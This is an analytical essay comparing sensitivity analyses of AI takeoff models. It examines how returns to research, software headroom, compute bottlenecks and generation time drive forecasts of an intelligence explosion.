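| Input | 3 years in one: chance at bottom → top of range | Variance explained alone | 10 years in one: chance at bottom → top of range | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
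| Returns parameter, r | 0% → 100% | 75% | 0% → 60% | 40% |
| Initial speed-up | 40% → 72% | 4% | 11% → 21% | 1% |
| Headroom | 52% → 60% | under 1% | 0% → 39% | 18% |

The returns parameter, r, ranks first on both measures for both outcomes. At three years, no other parameter is close. At ten years, headroom is a clear second and accounts for a little under half as much of the variance as r.

The inputs' individual shares of the variance don't add up to 100%, because some of the variance comes from inputs acting together. For ten years of progress in one year, this joint part is about two-fifths of the total, as large as the share of r alone. If r were 0.8, no headroom in the range would make ten years of progress in a year possible, so measuring headroom wouldn't help answer this question. Headroom would almost completely determine the answer if r were 3.5. A researcher who could measure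 only one at a time should therefore start with r, then study headroom if r turns out to be high.

The variance measure is much less helpful for fifteen years of progress in one year. Headroom alone explains only about a tenth of the variance, and r alone somewhat less. Nearly all the rest comes from the interaction between them, because such a rare outcome needs unusually high values of both. Headroom's first-order share is lower than it is for ten years of progress, even though the table of outcomes shows that limited headroom is what prevents fifteen.

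### How the width of each range drives the ranking

The second and third measures depend on how wide a range the modeller gives each input. A narrower range for r would lower its rank even if nothing about AI research were different.

Suppose researchers could narrow the uncertainty in r from a factor of three on either side of 1.2 to a factor of 1.5, a range of 0.8 to 1.8. For three years of progress in one year, r alone would then explain about 30% of the variance, down from 75%. The initial speed-up would explain about a third, up from 4%, making it slightly more important than r.

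Changing the headroom range has a less obvious effect. For ten years of progress in one year, the shares are:

| Headroom range (OOMs) | Chance of the outcome | r alone | Headroom alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 7% | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| 6 to 16 | 18% | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 to 22 | 27% | 54% | 15% | 31% |

Raising the upper bound on headroom hardly changes headroom's share of the uncertainty, even though headroom itself becomes more uncertain, and it more than doubles the share of r. Most of the added draws have ample room for ten years, so whether they succeed depends mainly on r. With the narrow range, most draws have too little room and the rest have barely enough, so r and headroom matter about equally, and success usually requires favorable values of both.

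The result changes again if the output is the number of years of progress instead of a yes or no. In a small analysis of variance on the nine first-year totals calculated earlier (for headrooms of 7, 10.5 and 14 OOMs and starting values of r of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4), r accounts for 85% of the variance, headroom for 7% and their interaction for 8%. If the headrooms are 7, 14 and 21 OOMs, headroom's share rises to about 13%. A wider range does make headroom more important by this measure, because high-r runs with 21 OOMs make nineteen years of progress in the first year. The yes-or-no measure counts those runs the same as a run that just reaches ten.

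It therefore matters how the ranges were chosen. Davidson and Houlden don't explain why they allowed a factor of three on either side of the median r. Davidson later thought he had probably understated the uncertainty about headroom. If he did, the stated ranges understate how much headroom matters for very large explosions.

The estimate of r also has weak points. One is the assumption that a doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of AI labour. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 or 2.5 in their calculation, with no other changes, gives a median r of about 1.0 or 1.5 instead of 1.2. The chance of three years of progress in one year would then be about 49% or 67%, and the chance of ten years about 13% or 24%. The difference in the ten-year chance is larger than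 the effect of restoring the full 14 OOMs in the headroom list.

One reader doubted that Davidson could treat smarter AI researchers as extra copies of ordinary ones. The reader pointed out that nobody has data on the research output of superhuman minds, and that a few months into an intelligence explosion the best systems might find ideas that no number of humans could. Davidson agreed that most progress would probably come from better researchers rather than more of them, and said that converting quality into quantity is a big source of uncertainty, which enters through the returns parameter, r.

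He also checked his median inputs, which imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute speeds up research 4-fold. A separate calculation, combining AI 2027's survey of researchers with Greenblatt's estimates of how capability grows with compute, gave only 2.2-fold. Another reader, who had corrected an error in that calculation, thought the two figures were still compatible given how uncertain the estimates behind them were. Even so, a gap of nearly a factor of two in such a central quantity shows that r is far from settled.

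An appendix to Davidson and Houlden's paper avoids the speculative conversion by counting only improvements that let the same AI run on less compute. This gives an r of about 1 to 2, so they still think it fairly likely that r is above 1. But the appendix leaves out the main estimate's final reduction for returns worsening before ASARA. The same proportional cut would move the range to roughly 0.7 to 1.4. That range includes values below 1, so this evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, which depends only on r.

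### What a full decomposition would need

The variance shares above are rough estimates made by hand. There appears to be no published variance decomposition of Davidson and Houlden's model, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports first-order Sobol indices for a different model. Davidson and Houlden published charts showing the effect of changing one input at a time, and the later reruns changed one range or assumption at a time. Neither approach can measure how much of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs.

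The analysis needs little computing power, since each run repeats four lines of code about a hundred times. An analyst would sample all four inputs together and calculate two shares of the variance for each. The first-order share is the part that would disappear, on average, if the input became known. The total share also includes the input's interactions with the other inputs, and equals the part that would remain, on average, if all the others became known. With the initial speed-up and p held at their medians, headroom's first-order share of the variance in the ten-year result is about 18% and its total share is about 60%. For r, the shares are about 40% and 82%. Quoting only one of headroom's shares could understate or overstate its importance.

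The analyst would also need to report several outputs, because the shares differ so much between three years, ten years and the number of years in the fastest year. The standard method assumes independent inputs, but the starting value of r already includes a guess about headroom. A careful analysis would therefore either sample the two jointly or start from more basic inputs, such as r as measured today and the distance from today's software to its limits.

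Some of the most important uncertainty lies outside the four inputs, in assumptions the model holds fixed: the path by which r falls, the recent doubling time of software, and the share of past progress that came from software. A decomposition that left these fixed could attribute most of the variance to r without testing the assumption that r declines in a straight line. Adding the path as a fifth input would be simple, but someone would have to assign a probability to each path.

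### Davidson's reading and the critics'

In the discussion of the paper, Davidson called the value of r "hugely important", while the paper describes the uncertainty about limits as "especially large". These statements are compatible, because Davidson was describing how much the forecast depends on r, while the paper was describing how little anyone knows about the limits. A very uncertain input can still have little effect on a particular result, and headroom has little effect on the chance of three years of progress in one year.

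One critic in the same discussion thought that headroom practically determines the answer. The critic argued that the model is so simple that its results depend almost entirely on its parameters, and that the key parameter is how many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains are available. Depending on that number, the critic said, the result could be slightly better software engineering, AI that puts every engineer and scientist out of work, or a superintelligence with godlike powers.

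The critic is right about the upper end of that scale. In this model, once returns are high, only headroom determines whether an explosion stops at fifteen years of progress or reaches thirty. The published probabilities are little use to anyone concerned mainly with the most extreme outcomes, because the chosen upper bound excludes most of those outcomes.

The claim doesn't fit the lower end of the published range. Even the lowest headroom, 6 OOMs, allows a million-fold gain in efficiency, far more than slightly better software engineering. Modest outcomes in this model come from low returns, which keep first-year progress small at any headroom in the range.

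That defence depends on the lower bound of 6 OOMs, which has received much less attention than the upper bound. With 4 OOMs of headroom, about 45% of r draws would be high enough for three years of progress in one year at the median speed-up, compared with 58% at 11 OOMs. With 3 OOMs, the share would fall to about 30%, and with less than 3, three years of progress would be impossible however high r was.

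## What do sensitivity analyses of other takeoff models find?

Davidson and Houlden report an amount of progress, so a different limit on software can change their answer. Most other takeoff models give a yes or no, a date, or the time between two milestones. In the three newest of these models, the inputs that matter most all help determine the returns to research, and a limit on software plays a small part or doesn't appear in the equations.

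### Will progress keep accelerating?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, asks whether AI progress would keep speeding up with chips and human researchers held fixed, and under what conditions. He objects to models that treat research as a single quantity of labour, because they imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

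Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on them. People do the remaining tasks, and extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. An explosion then requires two conditions:

```
efficiency returns   r_E = λη / β              must exceed 1
capability returns   r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)     must exceed 1
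```

Here λ and β have the same roles as in Davidson and Houlden's equation. Improving technology raises efficiency at a rate measured by η and shrinks the share of human-only tasks at a rate measured by μ. The remaining term, σ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how well tasks can substitute for one another.

If only efficiency improves, AI keeps getting faster at the tasks it can already do, but the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same total amount of computation over more tasks. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines how fast research progresses.

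Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. Tadepalli instead divides one observed growth rate by another. He estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and that research staff at leading AI companies has grown by 0.86 log points a year. The ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain acceleration.

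Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories but published only aggregate results. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, although the estimate of how work is spread over long tasks comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

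He then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

### What explains the uncertainty in that result

Tadepalli measured each input's importance with its first-order Sobol index, the share of the variance in outcomes that the input explains on its own. He estimated the index with a "pick-freeze" method, which compares pairs of draws that share one input and differ in all the others. The more closely the paired outcomes match, the more that input matters on its own.

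| Input | Central value | Range | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (tail index) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

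Knowing all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. Another 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those inputs. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Efficiency returns are Davidson and Houlden's r applied to the cost of running AI instead of the cost of training it, and efficiency progress is their numerator. In both Tadepalli's analysis and the earlier calculations for Davidson and Houlden's model, whether progress accelerates therefore depends mainly on returns. Tadepalli also shows which part of the returns estimate is weakest.

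The 45% still depends on how he set the ranges. He averaged four estimates of efficiency progress: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 log points a year. The lowest counts only innovations whose benefits don't depend on the scale of training. He also averaged the uncertainty in each estimate, but didn't add any for the differences between them. As a result, his range starts at 0.42 and practically rules out the lowest estimate.

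This seems to make little difference to the main result. In a rough recalculation where each draw uses one of the four sources, chosen according to the weight he gave it, the chance of an explosion remains about half. The share of variance from efficiency progress rises from 45% to a little over 50%.

Staff growth would account for more than 11% of the variance if Tadepalli used a wider range for it. He uses staff at the leading companies, which is reasonable because they produce the most advanced systems. But many of the algorithms behind those systems came from elsewhere, so the right measure of research input isn't obvious. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise the efficiency returns above 4.

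### Why a long-run test cannot register headroom

Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion if growth keeps accelerating as technology improves without limit. In a model with a ceiling, growth would eventually fall to zero, so the share of draws with an explosion would be 0% whether software had 6 OOMs left or 60. Headroom is missing from his variance table because of this definition, so its absence doesn't show that it is unimportant.

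The test also treats weak and strong explosions alike. When efficiency is the bottleneck, his equations imply that

```
growth rate = constant × (efficiency)^(λ(r − 1)/r)
```

where r stands for the efficiency returns. At his central estimate of 1.07, an efficiency gain of 11 OOMs would raise the growth rate about fivefold at most, since λ can't exceed 1. With λ at 1 and returns of 2.52, the top of his 95% interval, growth would become about 4,000 times as fast over 6 OOMs and 4 million times as fast over 11. All of these cases count equally as explosions. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, the distance to the ceiling would make the most difference when returns are high.

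Software might also reach its limits sooner on Tadepalli's measure of efficiency. The data behind his estimate mostly track how much less compute AI needs to reach a fixed score, and Davidson and Houlden see less room for that kind of gain. His model also counts better work on the same task as efficiency, but the data hardly capture it.

He doesn't claim to cover every kind of explosion. His equations always leave some tasks for people, so they never reach the full automation that Davidson and Houlden start from. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. He also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

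### When will AI do nearly all of the research?

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, forecasts a date. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to the forecasts behind AI 2027, from 33 parameters to 8. His model has two main equations:

```
dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)
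f     = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)
```

S is software efficiency, C is compute and L is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. The exponent v sets the speed of automation. Raising f from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), where e is about 2.72.

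Kwa's model has no ceiling on software efficiency (S). Only the share of research done by AI (f) levels off, because it approaches 100% but never reaches it. In most of Kwa's simulations, software efficiency rises by 3 to 7 orders of magnitude by 2035.

Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others from their ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI could do 99% of the research. Raising β, which makes software improvements harder to find, and raising 1/v, which slows automation, delayed that year the most. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median year was 2034. Slow automation pushed it past 2035 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than about a 37-fold efficiency gain. The relative weight of labour and compute in research mattered little, because both grew quickly in his scenarios.

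These two influential parameters also determine the model's counterpart to r. Once AI does most of the research, 1/(1 − f) grows roughly in proportion to S^v. If compute and human staff then stayed fixed, the growth rate would be

```
growth rate of S = constant × S^(αv − β)
```

and the returns parameter would be αv/β. The most favourable corner of Kwa's ranges gives a value of about 0.78, and the middle gives about 0.1. Software progress would therefore slow down in every simulation if compute stopped growing. This fits Kwa's statement that his assumptions rule out ever-faster exponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow that way. He describes the note as a forecast of timelines, not of takeoff, and says that AI with superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster than he predicts.

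If tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), Tadepalli's capability returns reduce to the same expression, and his central inputs would give about 1.35. So this quantity falls on opposite sides of 1 in two models with nearly the same structure. This is partly because METR gives labour a weight of only 12% to 35% in research, with compute making up the rest, while Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments.

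Adding a ceiling to METR's model would probably change the date of 99% automation only modestly. With the parameters near the middle of their ranges, reaching 99% automation requires about 6 OOMs more effective compute than in January 2026. Growing compute supplies a little over 2 of these, which leaves about 4 for software. Davidson and Houlden's limits lie 9 to 19 OOMs from today's software, counting the 3 OOMs they expect before full automation. Software would make the needed gains well before reaching such a limit, so a ceiling could delay 99% automation only by making improvements harder to find along the way. In METR's model, that would have much the same effect as a higher β.

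### How long from automated coding to superintelligence?

The full AI Futures Project model continues past that point. AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company. It then matches the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. From there AI research improves AI further, until progress levels off at what the project calls the limits of intelligence, a kind of ceiling that Kwa's version lacks.

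According to the project's sensitivity analysis, the date of automated coding depends mostly on how long the time horizon currently takes to double, whether later doublings get easier, and how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a company's coders. METR found that changing only the input for whether doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Six other inputs can also stretch this period beyond six and a half years:

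- how far AI must advance beyond the best human researchers before it outperforms top experts at almost everything
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, for which the 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace
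- how good AI's research taste is when it takes over coding

No limit on taste or software is on this list. The project says that limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the time to superintelligence, and it leaves them out when it estimates whether progress would accelerate. For that estimate, it compares m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, with β, which again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find:

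```
time to double the speed-up again = time for last doubling × 2^(β/m − 1)
```

This formula counts doublings of the speed-up, meaning how much faster AI makes research, rather than doublings of software, so it omits the parallel-labour exponent p. At the median values preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each doubling then takes about 20% longer than the last, equivalent to an r of about 0.79. The team's earlier AI 2027 forecast used values of r from 1.56 to 2.77, which made each doubling 22% to 36% shorter than the last.

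Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the newer model's simulations. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence within several years because compute keeps growing. The most influential input is the rate at which taste improves, which directly affects m and therefore this model's version of returns.

Limits matter little to this outcome because the project defines superintelligence by a fixed lead over people. The gap between AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the limits are well beyond that point, moving them further away hardly changes the time needed to reach it.

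But that point may not be close. If the best professional is about 5 standard deviations above the median, as in Greenblatt's example, a lead twice that size would take about 8.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute at his conversion rate. More than a fifth of Davidson and Houlden's headroom range lies below that. If headroom is that small, software alone might not get to superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project's result would depend on compute continuing to grow. The conversion is very uncertain, but it shows that the project's limits can be unimportant only if they are fairly high.

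The taste estimates have a similar weakness. The developers assume that taste grows exponentially with standard deviations of ability, and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. On that assumption, a researcher whose ability was three times as far above the median would have about 50 times the median taste. One reader of the model had no idea whether anyone at that level would find research ideas 50 times as good. A developer answered that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the assumption within the human range, and that the limits bend the curve down beyond it. The point at which the curve bends is therefore another estimate of headroom, in this case for the quality of research ideas.

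A second exchange shows how a simple sensitivity test can mislead. A user found that slightly changing how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4, even though this input was supposed to affect only the date of automated coding. A developer reproduced the result, then got the same takeoff of just over four years by lengthening the current doubling time instead. Both changes delayed automated coding until about 2040, when compute was growing more slowly. The developer thought the slower compute growth explained most of the increase, which would mean the time-horizon input affected the length of takeoff mainly by changing when it began.

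### An earlier model with the same falling returns

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), published by the funder Open Philanthropy, had already included a ceiling in a takeoff model. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model's main outcome is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. During that period, compute spending rises and chip technology and software improve.

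As in the later model, returns fall steadily to zero at the ceiling. Davidson introduced this rule for chips, partly because he expected their unusually high returns to move towards the average for the whole economy, and also applied it to software.

He found that the limit on hardware hardly affected his results as long as it was at least 10^25 operations per dollar. By the report's figures, a dollar of rented computing then bought about 4 × 10^17 operations, so this limit was more than 7 OOMs away. This fits the pattern in the AI Futures Model, where the ceiling stops affecting the time needed to reach a fixed milestone once it is comfortably beyond that milestone. The finding doesn't show how sensitive the results are to the software limit, which is much harder to estimate from physics.

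This model centers on a different gap, measured in OOMs, between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and that needed to train AI that can do all of them. A larger gap makes takeoff slower, while a larger headroom would make it faster or leave it unchanged. Readers comparing models can easily confuse the two because both are distances in effective compute.

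Epoch AI coded the model and presents its results in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, including a Monte Carlo run with 10,000 samples and a report on the importance of each parameter. The report's sensitivity analysis, which Epoch AI calls superficial, moves each parameter between conservative, best-guess and aggressive values while the others stay at their best guesses. Changing one parameter at a time can't reveal combined effects, which matter a good deal in Davidson and Houlden's later model.

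### Comparing the models

| Model | Outcome | Software ceiling | How the analysis varied the inputs | Inputs that drive the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Whether acceleration continues indefinitely | None | Six inputs together, with variance shares | Efficiency progress |
| METR | Year when AI can do 99% of AI research | None | One at a time, with the others drawn at random | Difficulty of finding improvements (β) and speed of automation (v) |
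| AI Futures Project | Date of automated coding, then time to superintelligence | Progress levels off at the limits of intelligence | Many inputs, with separate results for the two outcomes | Time-horizon trend for the date; improvement in research taste for the takeoff |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Returns fall to zero at the limit | One at a time, with the others at best guesses | Gap in training requirements, growth in investment, and tasks AI can't yet do |
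| Davidson and Houlden | Years of progress within a set period | 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation | Charts of one input at a time, and later reruns | Returns; also headroom for ten years or more |

Only Davidson and Houlden's outcome gets larger when software has more room to improve, so headroom may matter more than it appears to in the last column. The other outcomes are several forecasts of when AI will reach a fixed level and a long-run test that excludes ceilings. Returns to research affect all of these outcomes, so they would rank high even if headroom largely determined what happened after AI reached that level.

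The models that agree on returns are also not fully independent. All five use a version of the same growth equation, Kwa built his from the AI Futures Model, and both Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project rely on METR's time horizons. A mistake in the equation or in METR's data would therefore affect several models.

The modellers agree that returns to research matter but disagree about how high they are. Progress accelerates in 58% of Davidson and Houlden's draws and 49% of Tadepalli's. Research taste alone would be enough for acceleration in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, while Kwa's assumptions rule it out. These figures refer to somewhat different events. They reflect different views of how productive research will be, and the distance to a ceiling doesn't affect any of them.

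An analyst could use the AI Futures Model as it stands to study how far takeoff goes, by varying the limit on research taste and recording how capable AI is two or five years after coding is automated. These records could include simulations that have passed the threshold for superintelligence.

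## When would the assumed headroom not matter?

Extra headroom changes a takeoff only if software improves far enough to benefit from it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, it has little effect when the returns parameter, r, starts well below 1. Even with high returns, a takeoff could stall early if AI researchers run short of compute for experiments or if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Growth in the stock of chips, which the main model leaves out, would instead bring software closer to its ceiling.

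### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in a company's research, and the company gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips. Under the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, research output rises 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and even unlimited labour couldn't more than double it. If σ is 0, the extra labour doesn't raise output.

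Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software explosion. Their growth equation is

```
dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

explosive growth requires
    φ > 1                   if σ < 1
    φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1        if σ = 1
    φ + λ > 1               if σ > 1
```

A is the quality of algorithms, K is compute for research, L is labour, F combines K and L, and γ is the weight of compute. θ affects only the speed. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in Davidson and Houlden's notation, so it is below 1 if improvements get harder to find.

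When σ is below 1, unlimited labour can raise F only to a maximum set by the chips. Once F is near that maximum, research effort is practically constant while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning that each improvement made the next one easier. But then a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

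The middle condition is Davidson and Houlden's requirement that r be above 1. The last condition omits compute's weight because labour can eventually do without additional compute. Davidson and Houlden's median exponents are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which would give long-run returns of 2.4 instead of 1.2. At an r of 2.4, their simulation uses more than nine-tenths of its headroom within a year. Depending on the elasticity, headroom can therefore matter very little or almost entirely determine the outcome.

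### What the data on substitution show

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As compute got cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. That would make labour and compute good substitutes.

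The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding labour would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

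Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they set it to a third of training compute throughout, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate described research correctly.

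They also report that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results. One of them, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The new estimate is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to establish which side the true value is on.

Compute can also hold back an explosion without any hard limit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* keeps σ at 1 but gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which divides the effective returns to labour by roughly three, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden also lower r to account for compute, but only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that rising compute hasn't increased the number of experiments that size. If they had divided r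 by three instead and kept their next adjustment, it would have fallen to 0.75 even before their final reduction.

### How soon would a shortage of experiments end the explosion?

Erdil and Barnett base their doubts about a software explosion on evidence from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argue that at that value, a software explosion would fizzle out after less than one order of magnitude (OOM) of efficiency gains.

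Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He wasn't sure how they had arrived at one OOM, so he reconstructed the argument by calculating how fast software could improve with today's chips and unlimited labour. The second column below gives his results as multiples of the recent pace of software progress, assuming equal weights for labour and compute.

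The last column extends his calculation to a whole year. It assumes unlimited labour from the first day, no ceiling on software, and Davidson and Houlden's median β of 0.25.

| Elasticity, σ | Maximum pace | Most progress possible in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 0.6 years |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 1.0 years |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 1.1 years |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 2.3 years |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 3.1 years |
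| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 4.7 years |
| 1 | no maximum | no maximum |

The totals are small because improvements get harder to find and labour can no longer compensate. At a β of 0.25, each OOM of progress cuts the pace to a quarter of what it was. With the manufacturing elasticity, the first OOM would take about nine months, the second three years and the third twelve years. Erdil and Barnett's figure of less than one OOM is therefore about right if AI research resembles manufacturing.

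None of the totals with a maximum pace reaches 6 OOMs, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's headroom range. Headroom can still affect the totals slightly through the default rule's steady decline in r. At an elasticity of 0.83, raising the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs raises the first year's total from 2.0 to 2.2 years.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that making every researcher as good as the company's best would speed up progress 6-fold. That gain alone would reach the maximum speed-up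 implied by the manufacturing elasticity.

He also draws on the economist Chad Jones's idea that a factory can't do much with extra workers in the short run, but over the years companies invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Long-run estimates of σ are therefore closer to 1. A company with millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise its research within days or weeks. It would also need only one good way around the shortage, such as learning from much smaller experiments or building better scaffolding around existing models.

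The most contested part of Davidson's reply is his claim that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and that more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, published a few months later, that doesn't hold for the largest experiments, because better algorithms also raise the standard that a near-frontier experiment has to meet. Davidson had anticipated this objection, pointing out that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run had fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments haven't been a strict bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff on fixed chips, because total compute grew enormously over those ten years and researchers could run far more small experiments.

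One commenter on Davidson's note objected that the formula treats today's mix of labour and compute as balanced, with neither input scarcer than the other. Applied to a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the same formula would predict that no amount of superintelligent help could speed up research more than a few-fold, although hiring an ordinary staff would surely do better than that. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight OOMs since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If labour is now the scarce input, progress could speed up much more than the table suggests before chips limited it.

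Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not restrain an explosion in its early stages. He expects where σ falls in that range to make a large difference once AI labour exceeds the human contribution by about five orders of magnitude.

In Davidson and Houlden's later model, ASARA multiplies research labour 900-fold (three OOMs) on the first day, and the first year's worth of progress multiplies it by another 256. The formula then gives 21 times the original pace at an elasticity of 0.83, where the maximum is 32, and 480 times at an elasticity of 1. So even at the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, the shortage would start to limit progress after about one of the 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom, unless smarter researchers need fewer experiments than extra copies that supply the same labour. Davidson expects that they would, but nobody has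 measured it.

His own forecast allowed for this. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow by at least five OOMs within a year on fixed hardware, despite any bottleneck. The main model has no hard bottleneck. Its published results give a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of at least ten, so the chance of at least five must lie between those figures.

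### The time each round takes

Besides compute, the time it takes to produce each new AI system could hold up a large AI workforce. A company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls this time the generation time and argues that most models of takeoff neglect it.

A simple 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff shows why a minimum time per round of improvement matters. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the researchers complete infinitely many rounds by then. If every round took at least a month, only finitely many would fit into any period, and each would add a finite amount. Capability then could not become infinite on a particular date, though it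 could still grow faster than any exponential.

Ord proves that, in general, growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability keeps rising without bound. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little, because infinitely many generations with small gains can be enough, and even huge gains aren't enough if the generations don't get shorter fast enough. Standard growth equations obscure this because they treat each improvement as helping with the next one immediately.

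Ord notes that some rounds of improvement are already short. AI can redesign the scaffolding around a model in seconds, while better pre-training takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. But he expects the quick rounds to stop yielding improvements unless something else about the system changes. Daniel Eth and Davidson suggested in their earlier paper that AI could keep shortening its own training. Ord accepts that this could speed up progress for a while but, like them, expects training time to reach some minimum.

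Once rounds reach their minimum length, progress depends on how much each one adds. If every round adds a fixed amount, progress becomes linear. If every round improves the system by a fixed proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible, progress settles into a very fast exponential. Growth in an explosion might therefore accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a steady machine speed, and then level off as the system nears a ceiling.

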